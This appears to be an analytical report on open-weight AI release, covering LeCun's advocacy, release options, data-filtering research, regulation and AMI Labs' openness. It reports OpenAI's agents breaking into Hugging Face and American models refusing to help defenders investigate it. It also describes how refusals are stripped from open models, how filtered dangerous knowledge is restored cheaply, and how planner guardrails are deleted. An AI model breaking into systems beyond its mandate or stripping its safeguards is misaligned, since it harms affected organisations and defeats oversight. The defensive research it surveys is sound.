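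LeCun's account of his opponents' motives is inconsistent. In June he accused them of lobbying, which suggests that they gain from the alarm. In the autumn he told Forlini that Amodei was "completely deluded" and that warning of human extinction was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". If the warnings are sincere and bad for business, self-interest doesn't explain them well. A selfish motive would be a reason to check the warnings, but they could still be true.

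The supporters of open models have just as much to gain. Nvidia, which sells the chips that most of these models run on, organised the open letter against restrictions in July. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, which rents out computing power, also signed, according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). OpenAI and Google, whose leading models are closed, added their names only after people noticed their absence. Smaller companies also depend on open models. Harry Godfrey of the Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 of them, called a ban an "existential threat" to hundreds of firms.

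Interested parties also take part in research on the subject. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* has co-authors from Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, along with the head of the Open Source Initiative and many academics. LeCun told the UN that Nvidia, AMD, Intel and IBM had taken part in Project Tapestry's first workshop. Hardware makers gain from a plan in which dozens of countries each run their own training site.

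### Whether free weights favour those with the most computing power

LeCun compares the dangers of open release with the danger of concentration, and assumes that open release reduces concentration, which it may not. A model needs chips to run, so a free model is worth most to whoever owns the most chips. Suppose one company has 10,000 chips, another has 100, and neither has a good model. If a third company publishes one, the first can run 100 times as many copies as the second. Both are better off, but a gap in computing power that had mattered little now gives the first company a large lead in AI.

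The result changes if the large company already has a good model, because it then gains little from the release, while the small company gets a model it didn't have. This is closer to the present situation, in which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have better models than any that people can download. For now, open release probably narrows the gap in who can offer a capable assistant, but not the gap in computing power. Kapoor and colleagues likewise expect open models to increase competition among the products built on them, but not among the suppliers of chips and computing.

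Even so, large companies have advantages besides being able to build published models into their own products. They learn from their customers' conversations, whereas the developer of an open model generally doesn't see how people use it. A free model from a rich company can also put a smaller developer that has to charge for its own out of business, which would leave fewer independent foundation models for others to adapt.

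A serious incident could concentrate control more than any of this. If criminals used an open-weight model to shut down hospitals across a country, its government would probably restrict open release quickly, and the largest companies would be best able to meet the new rules. In July 2026, American officials were already discussing a ban in response to a capable Chinese model, even though no such disaster had occurred. People who want open models as a protection against concentrated control therefore have their own reason to take proliferation risk seriously.

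## Choosing between open release, restricted release and other remedies

In the keynote that Belshaw transcribed, LeCun called open platforms the only way to get a wide diversity of AI assistants. Whether he is right depends on how well the alternatives would work. Developers can release models with varying restrictions, and governments can act on proprietary assistants without anyone publishing weights.

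### Five ways to release a model

| Form of release | Variety of assistants | Independence from the supplier | Risk of misuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full open source | Highest, since others can also change the training | Highest, since others can build a successor | As with open weights, and the training method spreads too |
| Open weights | High, for anyone with the hardware | High for the copy in hand, low for the next version | High for dangerous models, since nobody can recall them |
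| Weights after a delay | The same, but later | Low until the weights arrive | The same in the end, but defenders get time |
| Weights for vetted institutions | Limited to those approved | High for those approved | Lower, until a copy leaks |
| Paid access | Limited to what the developer permits | Low | Lowest, since the developer can monitor and ban users |

Full open source and open weights allow much the same misuse, but only full open source lets a ministry train a successor to its current model, if it can pay for the computing power.

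Removing a published model's safeguards takes some skill, but only one team has to do it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that professionals can remove a model's refusals and publish the altered version for ordinary users to download. It therefore recommends a lower threshold for treating an ability as dangerous in open-weight models than in proprietary ones.

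Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 during its two-week delay. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, said that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified a delay on safety grounds before. But two weeks is short compared with the 90 days that security researchers customarily give a software maker to fix a flaw before they publish it, and Z.ai's ledger listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. Tse and colleagues present the release as a good example, though Z.ai's staff co-wrote their framework.

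A developer can instead give the weights only to approved institutions. CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe* compares this with restricted access to medical databases and warns that a version for AI would need careful new design. A single leak can defeat the restriction, as happened in 2023, when Meta gave the first Llama model to approved researchers in February and someone posted the weights on a public forum about a week later. If 50 institutions each independently have a 1% chance of leaking a model in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%.

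Vetting also lets whoever runs the checks decide who may build an assistant. A national library would probably pass, but an opposition newspaper might not if its own government ran them. In LeCun's comparison with the press, this would be like requiring a licence to publish.

Even paid access can produce some variety. In 2023, 40 Icelandic volunteers helped OpenAI train GPT-4 on their language's grammar and culture. Iceland got a better assistant but no copy of the model, and OpenAI decided which languages to help. A paid service can also exclude dangerous users. OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Such safeguards sometimes stop defenders as well. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that leading American models refused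 to help Hugging Face investigate the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, so Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2.

LeCun's claim that open platforms are the only safeguard is too strong if the goal is variety alone or independence alone. Paid access allows some variety, and under restricted release a vetted institution holds its own copy, which nobody can switch off remotely. But only open release offers both variety and independence to people whom no developer or government has approved.

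### Leaving dangerous text out of the training data

Users can remove an open model's filters and train away its refusals, so keeping the model from learning the dangerous material is a more durable protection.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They listed technical terms from 24,453 documents on weapons-related biology, and a program flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the total. The researchers removed all flagged documents from the first 500 billion tokens. For the last 50 billion, they made one version with all flagged documents removed and another in which a small model sorted the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. Sorting used less than 1% as much computation as training.

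The test questions covered fairly harmless knowledge related to biological weapons. Many could be answered without that knowledge, and always choosing the longest option scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a format in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance, while on unrelated subjects they did about as well as an unfiltered model.

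The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the filtered subjects. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best protections added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles broke the added protections but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. If a country followed LeCun's plan and fine-tuned a filtered model on its own literature, it would therefore be unlikely to restore dangerous knowledge by accident.

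Filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous text that someone gives it. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the input, as a search tool might, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking, an added protection that scrambles a model's processing of chosen subjects, prevented this. But none of the defences they tried stopped an attack that combined such passages with fine-tuning.

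### What it costs to undo the filtering

Ten times as much fine-tuning can still be cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) that reversing the protection in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing, if the attacker already had suitable text. They also trained protein sequence models without viral proteins. This made the models worse at predictions about viruses, but fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the ability for about $80, even in the largest model, which had 3 billion weights. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that Evo 2, a filtered model of genetic sequences, may not even need fine-tuning, because its internal activity predicted virulence about as well as that of an unfiltered model.

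Finding the text may be harder than paying for the computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that the data set and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and that a truly dangerous collection might require rarer expertise. Protein sequences are easier to get, because public databases hold them. Filtering therefore offers more protection against a lone novice using a language model than against a trained team, which could also publish its restored version of the model.

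Later methods of filtering training data are stronger, at least in small models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. An unfiltered model needed one seven-thousandth of the computation to match their largest token-filtered model on medical text, compared with about a thirtieth to match a model trained with whole documents removed. The effect grew with model size, although their largest model had 1.8 billion weights.

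Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by using the removed text in training. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. A model with about 1 billion weights then needed 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning to match an unfiltered model on medical articles, 20 times as many as with filtering alone. By the approximation C ≈ 6ND, that is about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, or 13 seconds on a chip that performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. The improvement is large, but the computation required would have to rise enormously to deter anyone.

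### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Filtering works best when a small part of the training text teaches the dangerous ability and most users can do without that ability, which is not the case for hacking skill. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) reports that harmless security knowledge is closer to hazardous security knowledge than harmless biology is to hazardous biology, so its experiments needed extra examples to keep the model from refusing legitimate questions. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that strong coding ability is useful for ordinary work but could also help attackers. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 entirely by training GLM-5.2 further, including on finding flaws, and the model's ability to exploit flaws rose more than the company had intended. Removing documents from the original training text would probably not have prevented this.

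Developers can also confine dangerous knowledge to one part of the model. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to steer this knowledge during training into a dedicated set of weights, which the developer can remove before release. Maiwald and colleagues point out that this can produce two models, a full one for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else.

The same tools can remove political knowledge. *Position* (2026) warns that keyword filters can cut out particular facts or historical events, and more advanced filters can cut out viewpoints. A government could leave a massacre out of a national model as thoroughly as O'Brien and colleagues left out virology, and users who had never heard of the massacre would not know what to restore. Full open source offers some protection, because outsiders can inspect the filter. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtering code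 and models but withheld the text they had removed, which shows that safety concerns can limit even this kind of openness.

### Remedies that need no release of weights

Competition law can make it easier to switch assistants. Its effect is best known from web search, where authorities in Europe, Russia and Turkey limited Google's ability to make itself the default on Android phones. The economists Francesco Decarolis, Muxin Li and Filippo Paternollo found that Google's share fell by less than one percentage point in Europe but by more than ten in Russia, which had a strong local rival, Yandex. Such rules therefore seem to work when a good alternative already exists. The Russian case is only a partial success, because users switched to a company under heavy pressure from the Russian government.

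Interoperability rules require a platform to work with its rivals' products. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that kept competing AI chatbots off WhatsApp. The order protected rivals' access to WhatsApp users, but it is too early to know whether it will change which assistants Italians use.

Publishing system prompts is cheaper and faster. xAI began publishing Grok's after the "white genocide" incident in May 2025. When Grok praised Hitler that July, outsiders could read a recent instruction not to shy away from well-substantiated "politically incorrect" claims, and could see when xAI deleted it. This gave them a clue to the cause, but publishing the prompt had not prevented the posts. xAI blamed them on other instructions, which suggests that a published prompt can be incomplete. Users also can't check that the published prompt is the one in use.

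Political-neutrality rules regulate a model's answers directly. On 23 July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that seek truth and are ideologically neutral. The order names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an example of the dogma that models must not favour. It applies to government purchases, but a company that sells the same model to everybody has a reason to follow it everywhere. Senator Edward Markey objected that the order gave companies a financial reason to avoid answers that would upset the administration. If LeCun is right that no neutral position exists, whoever enforces the rule has to choose which position to treat as neutral.

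In a cruder example of official pressure that month, Missouri's attorney general demanded information from four AI companies because chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. The federal order's effect on chatbots' answers is hard to isolate. OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias within four months of it, but the timing doesn't show that the order was the cause. One part of the order is less dangerous because it lets suppliers comply partly by disclosing system prompts and test results, which the public could judge if agencies published them.

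A government can also pay for its own assistant. In Britain's first trial of GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions using the government's website, nearly 70% of users found the answers useful, but officials judged them not accurate enough. A later trial ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The government chose the sources and instructions but still depended on an American company for the model. An open-weight model would have removed that dependence, though citizens would still have needed protection from the government's own influence, as they do with a public broadcaster.

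### What the law allows in late 2026

Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide, notes that many rules do not distinguish open-weight models from proprietary ones, and names the EU's AI Act as an exception. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on their models, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. A developer that publishes the weights under a free and open licence is exempt from the first two requirements, but must still follow a copyright policy and publish the summary.

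This exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers must test for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and secure the model, whether or not they publish the weights. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine general-purpose model developers that break the rules. The Act does not ban open release, but a developer that publishes its weights may struggle to show that it has reduced a risk it no longer controls.

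The limit leaves room for national models. The largest of Switzerland's first Apertus models has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The limit is a less reliable guide to danger. GLM-5.3 uses only 40 billion of its 753 billion weights for each token, so it would exceed the limit only after training on about 42 trillion tokens. The Commission can designate a dangerous model below the limit, but only after noticing the danger. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) finds significant gaps in how the Act and its code of practice deal with cyberattacks.

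American federal law leaves developers largely free to publish weights. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary framework for testing models before release. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reports that the framework covers only closed American models with leading cyber abilities. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the order gives the government access up to 30 days before release, and open models might face review later if their abilities jump. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not published the framework in October. The exemption helps developers of open models compete, but it leaves their models untested under the framework, even though an open release, unlike a closed one, cannot be reversed.

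Two Senate bills from 2025, neither of which Congress has passed, would go much further. One, from Josh Hawley, would ban imports of Chinese AI technology, which could cover downloading a Chinese model. The other, from Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers of the most powerful models to join a federal testing programme before release. Export controls are another option, but Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they work only at the right chokepoints. Hosting companies are likely to be one such chokepoint.

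Industry is pressing lawmakers to leave open models alone. *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es) reports that more than 230 companies and organisations have signed the July letter defending open models. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, made a similar appeal in early December, according to *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026).

### The same questions for two models

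*Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly, and proposes matching openness to assessed risk. Two hypothetical models show how this could work. Heather is a Scottish Gaelic assistant with 4 billion weights, trained by a university on 1 trillion tokens. Anvil is a very large model that is better at breaking into company networks than any downloadable model.

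| Question | Heather | Anvil |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What could a stranger do with the weights that they can't do now? | Run a good assistant in Gaelic | Attack networks that withstand today's open models |
| Can the developer remove the danger? | There is little to remove | Not without damaging its programming skill |
| Who needs their own copy? | Schools, clinics and a broadcaster, which are too small a market for most suppliers | Security teams that can't send their code to a supplier |
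| Would a delay help? | No | Yes, if software makers fix flaws in the meantime |
| What does the EU's AI Act require? | At most a copyright policy and a data summary | Risk tests, incident reports and security measures |
| What is the best first step? | Full open source | Paid access, with weights for a few vetted defenders |

Tse and colleagues would probably reach similar answers, since they recommend full release when the remaining risk is broadly acceptable and staged or gated release when it is tolerable only with precautions.

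The question about what a stranger could do is the marginal-risk test, and most of the rest of the decision depends on it. Suppose that open release is worth €100,000 a month more than paid access to Heather's users and €10 million a month more to Anvil's, and that one extra major cyberattack costs €1 billion. Releasing Heather openly is then worthwhile if it causes fewer than one such attack every 10,000 months. For Anvil, the limit is one every 100 months. Anvil's release is worth more, so its limit is looser, but Anvil is still far more likely to exceed its limit because Heather can't carry out attacks.

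The best choice for Anvil can change with time. If another developer will publish an equally capable model in five months, holding Anvil back until then costs its users €50 million. The wait is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a major attack by more than five percentage points. Once the other model is published, Anvil's weights would give attackers little they didn't already have, and its developer could publish them.

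Gaelic schools lose nothing while they wait for Anvil. But LeCun expects people to use the best assistant available, and if every leading model waited five months for open release, assistants built on open models would stay about five months behind, only slightly more than their present average lag of four months.

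## Checking AMI Labs' commitment to open research

Anyone who builds on open models depends on the developer to keep publishing them, and developers can change their minds. Before a ministry or hospital relies on a developer, it should ask exactly what the company has promised, what would stop it from breaking that promise, and what it has already released. AMI Labs is a good company to check because its executive chairman, LeCun, is the best-known advocate of open platforms.

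LeCun co-founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris in December 2025 after leaving Meta. In March 2026 it raised $1.03 billion, according to a timeline by FutureSearch, a research firm. The company builds world models and, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, isn't trying to build a better chatbot.

### What a world model predicts

A world model predicts what will happen next in a physical setting, usually in response to an action, whereas a language model predicts the next token in a text. Fortune (2026) compares a world model's ability with what babies learn from playing peekaboo. By about age one, they know that a ball that has rolled behind a couch is still there.

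AMI's researchers work on the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which LeCun proposed in 2022. One network, the encoder, turns each camera image into a list of numbers. A second network takes the current list and an action, and predicts the list for a later image. Training reduces the gap between this prediction and the list the encoder produces from the later image. A JEPA predicts lists rather than images because an image contains many details that nobody can predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move.

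The encoder could reduce the gap to zero by giving every image the same list, but the predictions would then be useless. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes this failure, known as collapse, as one of the central problems in training a JEPA. The usual remedy is to add a penalty that keeps the lists different from one another.

A robot can use such a model to plan. Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026), in *LeWAM*, give the robot a picture of the result they want, which the encoder turns into a list g. The program then proposes many action sequences, predicts the list ẑ(A) that each sequence A would lead to, and calculates a cost:

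C(A) = (1/d) Σᵢ (ẑᵢ(A) − gᵢ)²

where d is the length of the lists. It adjusts the sequences to lower their cost and picks the cheapest. The robot carries out the first few actions, looks again and makes a new plan.

Suppose the list had only two numbers, giving a cup's position on a table in centimetres, and the goal was (30, 10). One plan would leave the cup at (28, 10) and another at (30, 16). Their mean squared differences from the goal are (4 + 0)/2 = 2 and (0 + 36)/2 = 18, so the robot starts on the first plan.

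Other developers build world models that do produce images. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes one that can generate up to a minute of video. World Labs is the company of Fei-Fei Li, who spoke after LeCun at the Security Council.

### A promise of papers and code

On its website, AMI Labs says it wants to build the future of AI with industry and academic researchers "via open publications and open source". In March 2026 its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, promised to open "a lot of code".

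In these statements, "publications" means papers and "code" means the programs that train or run a model. Neither statement commits AMI to releasing the weights of any model. The website also gives no licence or date and doesn't mention training data. AMI could publish papers and code, keep all its trained models private, and still meet its commitment.

The missing weights matter less when the model is small. *LeWorldModel* describes a model with 15 million weights that researchers can train on a single graphics chip, so a university with the code and the data can make its own copy. If a large model were trained on recordings from factories, outsiders with the code would lack the recordings and perhaps the computing power. The code alone would give them much less than LeCun calls for when he speaks to governments about AI platforms.

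### Selling licences while publishing research

In *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong*, Becher (2026) describes an approach in which AMI publishes research and contributes open-source tools while developing products to license to businesses. Open research and licensing fit together well if AMI gives away its methods and sells trained models. A carmaker could read the papers and run the code, but it would still need data, chips and specialists to train a model of its production line, so it might prefer to pay AMI. Sacra, which researches companies for investors, likens AMI's business to that of Helsing, which licenses AI software for defence and integrates it into customers' systems.

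Publishing the weights would put that income at risk. Suppose AMI spends €40 million on a model and licenses it to ten manufacturers for €6 million each, making a profit of €20 million. If it also publishes the weights under a permissive licence and seven of the ten use the free copy instead, it earns €18 million and loses €22 million.

A non-commercial licence would avoid most of this loss, since researchers could study the model while manufacturers had to pay. Meta, LeCun's former employer, released an early world model under such a licence in February 2024, according to its announcement of *V-JEPA* (2024). But the licence would stop start-ups from building products on the model, which is one of the main things LeCun wants open platforms to allow.

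AMI also has a partner with special rights, Nabla, a health-technology company that LeBrun co-founded. Becher reports that Nabla supported his move to AMI in exchange for preferential access to AMI's future technology. FutureSearch reports that Nabla later announced an exclusive partnership to build healthcare AI on AMI's world models. Exclusivity would give Nabla little advantage if competitors could download the same model, so AMI has a reason to keep at least its healthcare weights private.

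### How Meta reversed its policy

Meta's experience shows that a general policy of openness can do little to bind a company. In 2023 people inside Meta disagreed about whether to release Llama 2. Supporters, including LeCun, prevailed, and in July Meta published the weights under a licence that allowed most commercial use. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed permission, so Meta could refuse its largest rivals.

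A year later Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained the reasoning in an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business, so releasing Llama did not undercut its revenue. In July 2025, when Meta was spending heavily on what he called personal superintelligence, he wrote that it would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta then moved away from open release, and LeCun had left by the end of the year.

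Zuckerberg could reverse the policy because Meta had decided on each release separately. The company had signed nothing that obliged it to publish another model, so people who had built products on Llama 2 had no right to the next one. Openness had served Meta's commercial interests, but it lost support inside the company when leading models became more expensive and more important to Meta's own plans.

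Meta could not take back the copies of Llama 2 that people had already downloaded, and some licences protect users more than Meta's did. Apache 2.0, for example, grants perpetual and irrevocable copyright permission. A developer that has published a model under it can stop publishing new versions, but can't withdraw permission to use the old one.

AMI's public statements are not binding, just as Zuckerberg's letter did not bind Meta. Wikipedia's *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs* lists it as a private company. French law would let it make a stronger commitment by becoming a *société à mission*, a company that writes social or environmental aims into its statutes and has an independent body check its progress. AMI's website mentions no such step. For now, LeCun's reputation is probably the strongest constraint, since he would face ridicule if his own company became secretive. But this works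 only while he stays and gets his way, which eventually stopped being the case at Meta.

A change of owner can also affect whether a company keeps its promise to be open. In September 2026, World Labs agreed to join the chipmaker AMD and spoke of building "widely accessible open models" (World Labs, 2026). Once the sale closes, AMD will decide whether to build them. AMD has a commercial reason to do so, because people who run open models need chips. AMI plans to earn money from licences, so it has less reason to give models away.

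### What had appeared by December 2026

Several works that people associate with AMI come wholly or partly from universities and other companies.

| Work | Institutions behind it | What outsiders got |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *LeWorldModel*, March 2026 | Mila (a Canadian AI institute) and Meta, according to French Tech Journal | Paper and code |
| *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, October 2026 | AMI, Brown University and New York University | Paper, code and a live demo |
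| *LeWAM*, October 2026 | Four universities in the United States, Switzerland and Canada | Paper |

Only the second of these papers lists AMI as an affiliation. Affiliations are a rough guide, because one person may work for several institutions. Randall Balestriero listed both Brown and AMI on that paper, but only Brown on *LeWAM*. LeCun also remains a professor at New York University, so a paper with his name on it isn't necessarily an AMI release.

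FutureSearch also lists theoretical papers on JEPAs from the spring of 2026, which came without weights or demos. In July the only entry on AMI's updates page was still its launch announcement. By early December the company had apparently published no weights for a large world model of its own. This isn't yet evidence of a broken promise, because AMI may not have a finished model to release. According to FutureSearch, LeCun told the BBC in July that AMI would refine its model until the end of the year and hoped for industrial uses in 2027.

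Secrecy has become an issue across the field, and TechCrunch reported on it among world-model companies on 18 September 2026. World Labs described Atlas in detail that month but asked people to request early access. MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, was much more open in November with PAN 2, which can simulate up to 20 seconds of video showing the result of an action. It published the model under Apache 2.0, including a video generator with 29 billion weights, according to gen-ai.news' *MBZUAI’s IFM Releases PAN 2, an Open 29B World Model* (2026). A large world model can therefore be open, though a university has less need than AMI to recover its costs through licences.

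### What others did with the published work

LeCun argues that research moves faster in the open because others can check it and build on it. Both have happened here. Fu and colleagues started with *LeWorldModel* and trained the part of the model that proposes actions together with the part that predicts their results. In ten simulated tasks, their robot reached its goal 93.5% of the time on average, compared with 50.9% for LeWorldModel. In one task, which involved moving objects, the rates were 83.3% and 2.8%. That is rapid progress for seven months, although it did not come entirely from outsiders, since Balestriero took part in the work.

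Balestriero and LeCun's October paper, *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026), presents a theorem about when models trained separately on images and on text end up with the same internal representation, apart from a rotation. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) disputed the proof the following month.

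The case named in that title is easy to work through. Training uses pairs of observations, and in the simplest version of the proof it tries to make

‖h(z) − h(z′)‖²

as small as possible, where h is the representation and z and z′ are the states of the world behind the two observations. If both observations show exactly the same state, then z = z′ and the expression is zero for every possible h. Training then can't favour one representation over another, so two models need not end up with the same one. The theorem assumes that the best representation is unique apart from a rotation, which rules this case out. But Balestriero and LeCun also describe a good pair as two observations of one scene, which sounds very much like it.

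The experiments don't depend on the theorem. On the same text, a model trained on good pairs matched an image model's representation as well as ordinary next-token prediction did, with 42 times fewer examples. Other researchers can test that result with the published code, which they couldn't do if AMI had only issued a press release.

### Little direct effect on what people read

AMI's releases provide little evidence about whether open platforms protect the flow of information, because even if AMI published everything it made, people would still have no new assistant to ask about an election. A model that predicts where a cup will slide contains no account of a politician's record that could be slanted or incomplete. LeCun's work for Project Tapestry is much more relevant.

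AMI's work has some indirect links to the control of information. Its website lists wearable devices among its intended uses, and LeCun expects smart glasses to make people rely on assistants even more. According to FutureSearch, LeBrun told TechCrunch in July that world models complement language models and will not replace them. Smart glasses might use a world model to detect that a pan is about to boil over, and a language model to answer questions about the news. An open world model would help more companies make such glasses, but the language model, its instructions and its sources would still determine what the wearer learned about politics.

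Healthcare bears more directly on control of information. If Nabla builds an assistant for doctors on AMI's technology, the model's predictions could affect what a doctor learns about a patient, and an exclusive deal would limit who else could offer an alternative. AMI's research also extends beyond the physical world. The model in the October paper matches text with images, and search tools can use similar models to select which documents to show.

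AMI also matters as an example. If it supports itself financially while publishing its best models, other companies will find it harder to say that openness is unaffordable. If it stops publishing them, opponents will point out that even LeCun could not make openness profitable. That would be evidence about the business, but it would not weaken his argument that concentration is dangerous.

### Whether openly released world models are dangerous

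The world models described here could plausibly be misused in machines that move. Becher mentions drones and robotaxis among the possible uses of AMI's technology, and a model that helps a delivery drone find its way around unfamiliar buildings could do the same for an armed one. The two dangers most often raised about open language models hardly apply to these models, which don't explain how to grow a virus or write code that breaks into a network.

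Safeguards may be even easier to remove than in a language model. AMI says that its systems will plan their actions "subject to safety guardrails". In a planner like the one Fu and colleagues describe, such a guardrail could be an extra condition, for example that no planned movement may bring the arm within 50 centimetres of a person:

minimise C(A), subject to distance(A) ≥ 50 cm

If the condition is in the planning program rather than the model's weights, anyone who runs their own copy can delete it without retraining. According to Forlini, LeCun said OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face in July, were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". A planner also pursues whatever goal its user sets. Fu and colleagues themselves say that physical deployment needs independent safety mechanisms, such as an emergency stop that works whatever the model predicts.

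The marginal risk looks low for now. Armed groups already fly drones with ordinary remote controls and autopilots, and an attacker needs the machine, its sensors and its explosives as well as the software. Authorities can try to control each of these, while a cyberattack needs only a computer. The technology is also at an early stage. French Tech Journal describes an experiment in which a planning method that combines two world models raised a robot arm's success rate at picking up and placing objects from 0% to 70%, which still means failure in three cases out of ten.

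This judgement could change for large models that work reliably outdoors and on cheap hardware. A model trained on a particular chemical plant would also be risky to publish, since it could help someone work out which valve to close to cause an accident. The plant's owner would presumably want to keep it secret too, for commercial reasons.

### Facts that would show the promise kept or broken

AMI could keep its own promise and still fall short of what LeCun asks of AI platforms. The table treats the two separately.

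| What AMI does after its first products | Its promise of papers and code | LeCun's standard for platforms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publishes papers and training code, but no weights | Kept | Not met |
| Adds weights under a non-commercial licence | Kept | Met for researchers only |
| Adds weights of its main models under a permissive licence | Kept | Largely met |
| Publishes papers without code | Half kept | Not met |
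| Publishes only old or minor work | Broken in spirit | Not met |

A useful way to tell these outcomes apart is to check whether outsiders can use AMI's publications to reproduce the method behind a product it sells. Counting papers would not be enough. The delay in publishing also matters, because a paper that appears six months after a product still helps competitors and universities, but one that appears after five years is mostly of historical interest.

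AMI could make itself easier to judge by stating in advance which kinds of model it will publish, under which licence, and what would justify an exception. Without such a rule, it can call any model it withholds a special case.

AMI will probably face more pressure to withhold its models as its money runs down. Sacra notes that the company isn't aiming for early revenue and depends on its first $1.03 billion lasting until it has products that businesses will buy. If AMI spent $250 million a year, the money would last about four years. Investors in the next round could then ask why customers should pay for a model that AMI also gives away.
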